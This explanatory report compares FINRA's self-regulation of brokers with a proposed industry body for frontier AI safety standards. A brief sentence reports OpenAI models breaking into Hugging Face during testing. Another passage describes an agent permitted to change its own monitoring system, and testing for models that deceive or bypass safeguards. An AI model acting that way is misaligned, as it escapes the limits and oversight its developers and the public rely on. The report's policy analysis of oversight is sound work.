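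New fees normally take effect as soon as FINRA files them with the SEC, as do changes that FINRA designates "non-controversial". The SEC can suspend them within 60 days. On June 2, 2025, FINRA used this process for a rule that delays a firm's expulsion until the SEC has had a chance to review it. The SEC invited comments in the Federal Register (2025) two weeks later, after the rule had taken effect.

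### From an examination to a penalty

FINRA examines firms on a schedule that depends on how risky it considers them. It also opens investigations in response to customer complaints, tips and suspicious trades that its computers flag. If staff find a violation, they can either ask the firm to correct it or refer the case to the enforcement department. Most enforcement cases end in a settlement, in which the firm accepts a penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

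In a contested case, a hearing officer employed by FINRA normally sits with two panellists from the industry. The loser can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, and FINRA's board may choose to review the council's decision. The firm then has 30 days to apply to the SEC for review.

The case of Alpine Securities, a broker in Salt Lake City, went through all of these stages except a review by the board. During a 2018 examination, FINRA staff learned that Alpine intended to charge customers $5,000 a month just to keep an account, according to AltsWire's *Alpine Securities Expelled by FINRA Amid Federal Court Fight Over Regulator's Constitutionality*. The enforcement department filed a complaint in 2019. In March 2022 the hearing panel found that Alpine had misused customers' money and securities, traded without permission and charged unfair prices. In its decision, FINRA's *Department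 of Enforcement v. Alpine Securities Corporation* (2022), the panel ordered that the firm be expelled, pay restitution to customers and permanently stop the misconduct.

Alpine appealed to the council, which took three years to decide. Shumaker's *FINRA Issues Administrative Order and Decision Regarding Alpine Sanctions* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the council upheld the expulsion but cut the restitution from $2.3 million to $802,678. Alpine applied to the SEC for review in April. A government shutdown then stopped the SEC's proceedings for 43 days, and the SEC's *Order Granting Third Motion for Extension of Time* (2025) gave Alpine until January 2026 to file its last brief. As of June 2026, eight years after the examination, the SEC's docket, *Administrative Proceeding File No. 3-22471*, listed no decision. Alpine fought harder than most firms, so its case is closer to the maximum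 length than to the average.

Expulsion is rare. FINRA reported these results for 2025, and FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* supplies the total for fines:

| FINRA's work in 2025 | Number or amount |
|---|---|
| Scheduled examinations of firms | 970 |
| Other examinations and investigations, some still open | Over 6,500 |
| Cases referred to the SEC, other regulators or the police | 1,729 |
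| People suspended | 235 |
| People permanently barred | 187 |
| Firms suspended | 4 |
| Firms expelled | 1 |
| Fines | $74.2 million |
| Restitution to customers | $17.1 million |

FINRA suspended or barred about one in 1,500 registered people. That could mean that brokers mostly behave well or that FINRA misses a lot of misconduct, and it is impossible to tell which from the number of penalties alone.

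Unlike INPO, which keeps its grades secret, FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary histories, so independent researchers can study them. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used these records to study US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7 percent had a record of misconduct, and these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly half of advisers with new misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 percent of those who lost their jobs found work in the industry within a year. The study shows that many offenders stay in the business under FINRA's supervision, but it doesn't compare this market with one regulated in some other way.

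### Public and industry governors

FINRA's by-laws require its board to have more public governors than industry governors. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors: three from small firms, one from a medium-sized firm and three from large ones. The reserved seats give small firms representation they would not have if votes depended on fees. The board appoints the public governors, who cannot have a material business relationship with a broker.

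The dispute is over how independent these public governors are. The by-laws class people as industry representatives if they worked for a broker within the past year, so a former executive may be able to return as a public governor fairly soon after leaving. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) describes a concern about "composition drift", in which public governors' conflicts of interest change over time and pull the board away from the public's priorities. It does not cite a vote in which this led to the wrong outcome. A majority of outsiders also helps less if the insiders understand the business much better, as they often do in a technical field.

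FINRA defends its structure by arguing that its members contribute knowledge a government agency would lack, and that the SEC oversees its governance and must approve most of its rules. This reasonably answers the concern that brokers could write themselves a weak rule in private. It is less persuasive on enforcement, where the main risk is that FINRA fails to bring a case, because the SEC then has no filing to reject.

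### Whether the penalties are too light

Brad Bennett, who once ran FINRA's enforcement department, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. Suppose a broker saves $4 million a year by understaffing its compliance department, and FINRA catches it once every five years and fines it $10 million. Over five years, the broker saves $20 million and comes out $10 million ahead. To remove the profit, FINRA would have to double the fine or catch the broker twice as often. Bennett's criticism carries weight because Bennett knew the cases firsthand, but Kahn reports no figures from Bennett on what any firm saved.

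FINRA says that it sets fines according to the facts of each case and its published guidelines, which take deterrence into account. It also says that restitution comes first, that it could meet its budget without collecting any fines, and that fines have no effect on employees' pay. Its board must separately approve any use of money from fines, for example on investor education. These rules address the complaint that FINRA fines brokers to enrich itself, but they do not show that the fines are large enough to deter a big firm.

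A second criticism concerns the brokers most likely to cheat their customers. FINRA gained the power to label a high-risk firm "restricted" and make it set aside money that it cannot withdraw without permission, but it labeled no firms in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms, used public records of customer complaints, regulatory trouble and ties to expelled brokers to identify at least 13 firms that it thought qualified.

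SLCG's clients may benefit if FINRA seems lax, but SLCG based its count on public records that others can check. The rule itself may explain part of the gap, because a firm that meets the numerical test can dismiss some of its brokers to get below the threshold, and then argue its case, before FINRA decides. Some of the 13 firms might have avoided the label this way. Still, FINRA labeled no firms in the rule's first year, which is hard to reconcile with the rule's aim of protecting investors quickly.

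Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokers that fund it over investors, and whistleblowers have complained that it does little about problem brokers at major firms such as JPMorgan Chase. These accusations are harder to assess because outsiders cannot see the investigations FINRA closes without action.

### Alpine's constitutional challenge

In addition to appealing within FINRA, Alpine sued in federal court in October 2022, arguing that FINRA exercises government power without the controls that the Constitution places on government officials. In April 2023, while the appeal was still undecided, FINRA began a faster proceeding to expel the firm. FINRA said that Alpine had committed more than 35,000 violations of the order to stop its misconduct and had charged over $4 million in unreasonable fees and commissions, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses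 Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*.

An expulsion in such a proceeding took effect before the SEC had reviewed it. A broker could apply for review, but it had to stop doing business in the meantime unless the SEC agreed to suspend the expulsion. Even if the broker won, its customers and staff would probably have left by then.

On November 22, 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the deadline for requesting a review had passed. Courts allow a private body to help a government agency regulate as long as the agency keeps control. The judges thought Alpine was likely to show that FINRA would break this principle by closing a firm on its own authority. All three agreed on that but split 2–1 over FINRA's broader powers, as Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Enjoins FINRA from Expelling Member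 Before SEC Review* (2024) explains. The majority let the disciplinary proceeding continue and did not decide whether the President should appoint FINRA's officers. Judge Justin Walker, dissenting in part, would have ruled more broadly against FINRA.

The ruling was preliminary and concerned a single firm, but FINRA changed its rules for all firms. It filed the change the day the Supreme Court, in *Alpine Securities Corporation, Petitioner v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, et al* (2025), declined to hear Alpine's appeal. The new rule also covers expulsions in ordinary disciplinary cases and some other ways of ending a firm's membership. It does not cover bars on individuals or fines, and it does not help a firm that ignores the charges or skips FINRA's internal appeal. The drawback is that a firm FINRA considers dangerous enough to expel can stay open while the SEC deliberates,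 which in Alpine's case has taken more than a year.

The rest of the lawsuit returned to the trial court, where Judge Beryl Howell dismissed it in April 2026. Howell ruled that FINRA is a private organisation, so the President has no constitutional authority over its staff, and that the SEC controls it closely enough for its role to be lawful. Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* quotes Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer for brokers in other cases, who disagrees. Kennedy calls the SEC's review "symbolic at best" because it depends on a record that FINRA compiled under procedures less favourable to the defence than a court's. The council's decision to cut Alpine's restitution by about two-thirds suggests that appeals can matter, but the council is part of FINRA, so the cut did not result from SEC review.

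Howell did not decide whether brokers facing FINRA penalties are entitled to a jury. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case brought by the investment manager George Jarkesy, that the SEC cannot seek fines for securities fraud before its own in-house judges. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reported that Howell held Alpine had to raise its similar claim against FINRA directly in an appeals court. Alpine's lawyers said they would appeal.

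That June, another appeals court ruled that FINRA could discipline Eric Smith, a brokerage owner who had never registered with it, but raised doubts about deciding such cases without a jury, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026). If the courts require juries, FINRA could still write rules and examine firms, but it might have to leave contested fines to the SEC and the federal courts.

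## The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an industry body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to write safety standards for companies that build the most capable models. The idea comes from a July 2026 essay in which Demis Hassabis called for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA. Hassabis wanted the industry to fund the body and the federal government to oversee it. The three companies' plan keeps the industry funding without the federal oversight, so developers could ignore the Authority's standards, whereas US brokers must follow FINRA's rules.

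### Hassabis's plan

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, argued that commercial and geopolitical competition was pushing AI forward faster than anyone could understand it. He therefore proposed that the United States set up a "Standards Body", either as a public-private partnership or as a self-regulatory organisation, under federal oversight. Industry would provide most of the money, since the body would have to attract first-rate engineers and pay for the computing power to test large models. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis did not specify how many seats each group would have, who would appoint the members or how the companies would divide the cost.

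The Standards Body would decide which models count as frontier models by setting thresholds on benchmarks and updating them regularly. The EU and California instead use the amount of computation that goes into training. Benchmarks can identify a capable model that was trained with little computation. But a model has to be tested before anyone knows whether the rules cover it, and a developer could train its model to score just below the thresholds to avoid the rules.

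The body would encourage developers above the line to publish technical details of their models, guard against intruders, vet key employees and pay for enough safety research. It would also review their models:

1. At first, developers would voluntarily share each frontier model with the body up to 30 days before release.
2. The body would test the model's abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other dangerous fields, and look for signs that it deceives people or tries to bypass its safeguards. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories would help with tests that bear on national security.
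3. Once the tests had proved effective and robust, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US market.
4. After release, developers would work with the body to fix critical vulnerabilities.

Hassabis suggested updating the tests about every three months and replacing those that had become too easy. Developers would help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own tests and keep them secret, so nobody could train a model on the answers. The rules would apply to open and closed models from any country, but weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

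"Up to 30 days" sets a maximum but no minimum, so a developer could comply by handing over its model three days before release. A review tied to release can also come too late. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was testing them, and a developer may use a model internally for months before selling it.

The move from voluntary to compulsory testing is the most important step in the plan, but Hassabis did not say who would decide when the tests were good enough to become compulsory. A developer that expected to fail would have an incentive to argue that the tests needed more work. FINRA membership is compulsory because Congress passed a law, and an AI body would probably need one too.

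### From a White House draft to an industry plan

The White House invited companies to review a new AI safety framework in early August (SiliconANGLE, *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework*, 2026). It also considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order. The order stalled after the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) attributes the failure to a lack of support inside the Trump administration. The two accounts are compatible, since Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against a standards body (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026).

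李 reports that the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. This may have been a sensible way to get technical agreement first, but it also left the three companies to plan a regulator for themselves and their competitors.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began their talks before the public alarm over AI that September. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Hassabis's essay prompted the talks. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* also dates them to before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to coordinate their testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the talks three days later. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety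 Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies wanted to launch a body that would have no government oversight, either by the end of the year or early in 2027.

### What the Authority would do

Most of what is known about the Authority comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. As 李 summarises their account, it would have four main tasks:

| Task | What it might involve |
|---|---|
| Support outside testing before a model's deployment | A common list of tests and the access each tester needs |
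| Write rules for reporting safety and security incidents | What developers must report, to whom and how soon |
| Turn developers' voluntary promises into specific practices | A minimum set of tests for a company that has promised to "test for dangerous capabilities" |
| Set qualifications for auditors and auditing organisations | Technical skills and limits on financial ties to developers |

The second column gives possible examples, because the companies have not published a draft. Standards this detailed would specify much of what ISO/IEC 42001 leaves to each company. The third task may be the most useful, because nobody can check whether a company has kept a promise to act responsibly until someone defines what that requires.

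The companies had not settled whether the Authority would test models itself, who could join, or how it would choose which models to cover. Stan notes that the Authority's enforcement powers were also unclear. The working group expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round, though their models could come under the standards later if they became capable enough.

The candidates for chief executive, chair and other leading posts included Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden, the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June 2026, about becoming chief executive. The companies had not yet contacted some of the other candidates.

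Experts without ties to the industry are hard to find. Two possible scientific advisers, Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes, know the subject well, but each would have to stay out of some decisions. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the government's testing centre. Barnes founded and runs METR, a non-profit that evaluates models and might need the Authority's approval as an auditor.

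By early December 2026, the companies had not announced a launch, a chief executive or a list of members. The White House accord of September had meanwhile acquired deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what its six signatories agreed to do:

| Commitment | Due by the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety-monitoring team | December 2026 |
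| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance | January 2027 |

The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord in many respects but finds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

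The accord requires each company to hire an auditor by the end of December, but the Authority, which would decide which auditors are qualified, does not yet exist. A company can therefore choose an auditor by its own criteria and pay it directly, the same arrangement that produced many false pollution reports in Gujarat.

### The government's own testing centre

The US government already tests frontier models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. The Commerce Department renamed it CAISI and changed its emphasis in June 2025. It may have been renamed again since. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, refers to a partner called the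 "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence". That would fit the campaign to replace the term "AI" described in Hendrix's *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (2026).

According to 李, some members of the Authority's working group doubt that CAISI has the resources to test increasingly complex models, and they would like to add to the tests it runs. Their doubt is reasonable, as Congress provided no more than $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024. An industry body could pay higher salaries and buy more computing power.

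But CAISI has two advantages that money cannot easily buy. As a government body, it can obtain classified information more easily than a private one can, and a tester may need such information to judge whether a model's advice about a nuclear weapon is correct. CAISI also does not depend on the companies for its budget. A sensible division of work would leave national-security tests to CAISI and let the Authority handle common test methods, incident reports and the qualifications of auditors.

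If CAISI and the Authority tested the same model, they would need a rule for handling disagreements. Suppose CAISI found that a model could write a dangerous cyberattack, while the Authority's testers, who had made fewer attempts, found that it could not. The developer would prefer to publish the second result. The two tests can check each other only if the people deciding on the release see both results.

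### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers usually work with a finished model through the same kind of connection that customers use. An embedded evaluator gets access to a developer's staff, documents and internal systems, much as an employee would. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that this access can reveal risks that depend on how a company uses and controls its models. For example, an outside tester could not see that engineers had given an AI agent permission to change its own monitoring system.

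GovAI, a research organisation, recommends that assessments start with how developers monitor the AI agents they use internally, what those agents may do, and whether the models are aligned. It wants the assessments to be continuous and the evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every three months. The evaluators should also have a clear way to raise urgent concerns. Such a rule might have helped at Peach Bottom, where INPO's private warnings had little effect for more than two years.

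In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees this kind of access. According to its *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November, giving access to METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI, states that these evaluators publish independently, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

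Over 100 researchers and other experts had set out conditions for such arrangements in September. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks companies to embed several organisations and leave them full editorial control. Under its conditions, evaluators should not be owned or governed by a frontier developer, have other significant business with one, or receive payment that depends on their findings. The redaction rights at Anthropic and OpenAI depart from full editorial control, but only slightly if they cover just trade secrets and details that attackers could use.

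The Authority would struggle to meet these conditions if it did its own testing, because frontier developers would govern it. It could be more useful if it wrote a standard contract for embedded evaluators, with fixed limits on redactions and delays. Each developer now negotiates its own terms, and an evaluator that asks for too much risks losing the work to a less demanding one.

### Proposals that give government a larger part

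Amodei has proposed a federal agency, although Anthropic is also helping to plan the industry body. An agency empowered by Congress could demand documents from every developer, including those that never join an association. But Congress would have to create it, and it might have to compete for engineers while paying government salaries.

Three bills in Congress would give the job to a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

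| Proposal | Who would test models | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's Standards Body | The body, with federal agencies and outside auditors | Voluntary review at first, then a compulsory test |
| Standards Authority | Not decided | None announced |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Every advanced model would need approval |
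| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest of the three bills. It would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI systems that do AI research. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider a very long wait given how fast AI is advancing. The draft has one Republican backer, and the other two bills have none.

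The Authority's future depends partly on which approach Congress prefers. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills rely on private verifiers, so the regulator might adopt the Authority's qualifications for auditors. Under the SAFE AI Act, government employees would do much of the work proposed for the Authority. In either case, an industry body could start sooner than a government regulator and write the first drafts of the tests.

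*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, published in November 2026, proposes that the government set hazard levels. This would separate the political judgement of how much danger the public should accept from the technical work of measuring that danger. Officials might, for instance, ban the release of any model that enables a novice to shut down a regional power grid. Engineers would then work out which test results show that a model can do this. Boeing's rating of MCAS shows the risk of letting a developer set its own hazard level.

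A plan by authors at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, deals mainly with money. It would keep company money out of rule-writing, to address the suspicion that developers will pay only for rules they like. It would also tie funding to model access, because testers need both. A well-funded laboratory learns little if a developer withholds its best model, and access is of limited use to a laboratory that cannot afford a long series of tests. But somebody else would have to pay the rule-writers, and a public budget can shrink whenever a government loses interest.

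Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has proposed an international forum. Stan reports that at the UN Security Council on 23 September, Altman called for national and international standards and said OpenAI would slow down. A day earlier, 21 countries and the EU had called for international oversight of frontier AI. A US body cannot inspect a developer in China or France that sells nothing in the United States, but a forum could at least agree on common tests. Each government would still have to enforce the results at home, so the forum could complement any of the national proposals but would not replace them.

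### Objections to a body run by the leading companies

Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading US developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails. As quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he said the dispute was "over who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect.

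Hassabis's proposal partly protects smaller developers, since any developer could qualify as a frontier lab and weaker models would be exempt. But Hassabis expects the "Frontier Lab" title to carry prestige, and a bank choosing between two chatbots may treat the Authority's approval as a mark of safety. An exempt company such as Cohere could then lose sales because its model was not powerful enough to qualify for testing. Letting smaller developers take the tests voluntarily, at a low price, would reduce this problem.

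The leading developers could write tests that suit their own methods and that growing companies must pass just as they catch up. Cohere competes with these developers, so Gomez has a commercial interest in the dispute, as do the companies planning the Authority.

Hassabis wants developers to fix critical vulnerabilities after release. This is a particular concern for open-weight developers, which publish their trained models for anyone to download, because they cannot update copies that people already have. That alone may mean their models need to meet a higher standard before release. Hassabis promised open-source representatives seats on the board, where they could argue about how high to set that standard. The Authority's reported plan to leave out many open-weight developers at first would spare them the burden of complying, but it would also exclude them from the early decisions and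 leave some models untested.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has objected that the arrangement is voluntary. A developer in a close race could skip a test when it mattered most. Hassabis would presumably reply that the voluntary period is temporary and gives the body time to find out which tests work. That is a fair defence of the July proposal, which included a plan to make testing compulsory. It does not help the September version much, because the companies removed the government oversight that would have led to compulsory testing.

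Others doubt the need for another institution. 李 reports that a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding new bodies. Three of the Forum's founders are behind the Authority, so they will have to explain why the new body can achieve what the Forum has not. Specific requirements and published audit results would be a convincing answer.

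In September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called predictions that AI could destroy humanity irresponsible and "not grounded on science". Nvidia still signed the White House accord two weeks later and agreed to hire an auditor. Much of the Authority's work would be worthwhile even if Huang is right, since common incident reports and competent auditors also help with ordinary security failures.

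### Antitrust limits on a standards body

US courts have taken the "cartel" problem seriously in other industries. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court considered a safety code that required boilers to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices until a small competitor, Hydrolevel, won over an important customer with a version that had a time delay.

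A McDonnell & Miller vice-president was also vice-chairman of the society's committee on heating boilers. He and the committee's chairman helped draft a question to the society about devices with a time delay. The society passed the question to the chairman, who wrote a reply suggesting that such devices were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople then showed the reply to customers. Hydrolevel's business failed, and it sued.

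The Supreme Court held the society liable even though the society had gained nothing and its leaders had not approved the scheme. The volunteers had acted with the society's apparent authority, and the Court reasoned that liability would encourage such bodies to supervise their volunteers. The Authority would face the same risk if, for example, an OpenAI employee on one of its committees issued a misleading interpretation that made a competitor's model look unsafe.

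*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a vote on an electrical code. The National Fire Protection Association publishes the code, which many states and cities write into law. It was considering whether to allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, as an alternative to steel. Steel producers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change at its annual meeting. The members rejected plastic by 394 votes to 390. A jury awarded a plastic producer $3.8 million, which the law tripled.

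Allied Tube argued that it had only tried to influence a code that governments would later adopt, and that antitrust law protects lobbying. The Court disagreed, because the association was a private body whose members had economic interests in the result. The Court accepted that private safety standards can benefit competition, but only if procedures keep members from using the standards to exclude rivals.

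The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gave standards bodies the same protections as joint research ventures like SEMATECH: the rule of reason and, after notification, exemption from triple damages. To qualify, a body needs open procedures, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and decisions by consensus. A closed group of three developers would have trouble meeting these requirements.

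The 2004 Act protects the standards body but not the companies that take part in it. In a case like *Hydrolevel*, the society might now pay less, while McDonnell & Miller could still owe triple damages.

Government supervision can provide stronger protection against antitrust claims. In 1963 the Supreme Court allowed a claim against the New York Stock Exchange, which had ordered its members to cut off a Texas broker's telephone connections without giving the broker a hearing. No federal agency could review that decision. In 1975 the Court rejected a claim over the exchange's fixed commissions because the SEC had the authority to supervise them. The Authority would give up federal oversight, so it would lose the chance of a similar defence unless Congress gave it an explicit exemption.

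The legal risk therefore depends on the task. Publishing a test method that anyone may use is fairly safe. Refusing to certify a rival's model is riskier and calls for written reasons and an independent appeal. The coordinated slowdown that Hassabis included as a last resort would probably need a law authorizing it.

### What dues of 1 percent would raise

The companies have not published a formula for dues. SEMATECH charged its members 1 percent of sales, with a minimum and a maximum. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. One percent of that is $1 billion a year, over 80 times the total the AI Safety Fund has raised since 2023.

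A cap on each company's dues would change the result dramatically. Suppose one large developer has revenue of $60 billion, another has $40 billion and a newcomer has $500 million:

| Cap per company | Dues of the largest | Dues of the second | Dues of the newcomer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $600 million | $400 million | $5 million | $1,005 million |
| $500 million | $500 million | $400 million | $5 million | $905 million |
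| $250 million | $250 million | $250 million | $5 million | $505 million |
| $100 million | $100 million | $100 million | $5 million | $205 million |
| $15 million, as at SEMATECH | $15 million | $15 million | $5 million | $35 million |

With a cap of $100 million, the largest company would pay 0.17 percent of its revenue and the newcomer would pay 1 percent, which would support Gomez's complaint. Exempting every company's first $1 billion of revenue would address the complaint at little cost. With this exemption and no cap, the newcomer would pay nothing, the other two companies would each save $10 million, and the total would fall only to $980 million.

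To see what these sums could buy, assume that the Authority spends half its budget on staff at $500,000 each, including benefits and office costs. It spends another 40 percent on renting AI chips at $3 an hour and the rest on everything else:

| Annual budget | Staff | Chips running all year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1,000 | About 15,200 |
| $200 million | 200 | About 3,000 |
| $30 million | 30 | About 460 |

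If testing one model took 1,000 chips for 30 days, each test would cost $2.16 million. The smallest budget would pay for five such tests a year. With a $200 million budget, the Authority could test 20 models for about $43 million and have almost half its computing money left. Testing alone would not require $1 billion. A body with that budget could also fund a large programme of shared safety research, which the reported plan does not include.

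These estimates depend on salaries and computing prices. The best AI researchers earn far more than $500,000, and the cost of computing changes quickly. Annualised revenue is also projected from recent sales, usually by multiplying a single month's revenue by 12. If the Authority based its dues on the previous full year, as SEMATECH did, a fast-growing company would pay well under 1 percent of its current revenue.

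Google creates a further difficulty because it earns most of its money from advertising. Its parent company, Alphabet, earned $350 billion in revenue in 2024, so 1 percent would be $3.5 billion, over three times what OpenAI and Anthropic would pay together. Charging Google only for its AI revenue would be fairer, but the company would have to estimate how much of its search income depends on AI, and it would have a reason to choose a low figure. The Authority could instead charge for each frontier model it covers, or for the computing power a developer uses in training.

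Whatever the formula, the Authority would depend on very few payers. In the uncapped example, it would lose 60 percent of its income if the largest developer left after an unfavourable audit. Reserves like FINRA's could keep it running for a year or so, but the developer would remain outside the Authority.
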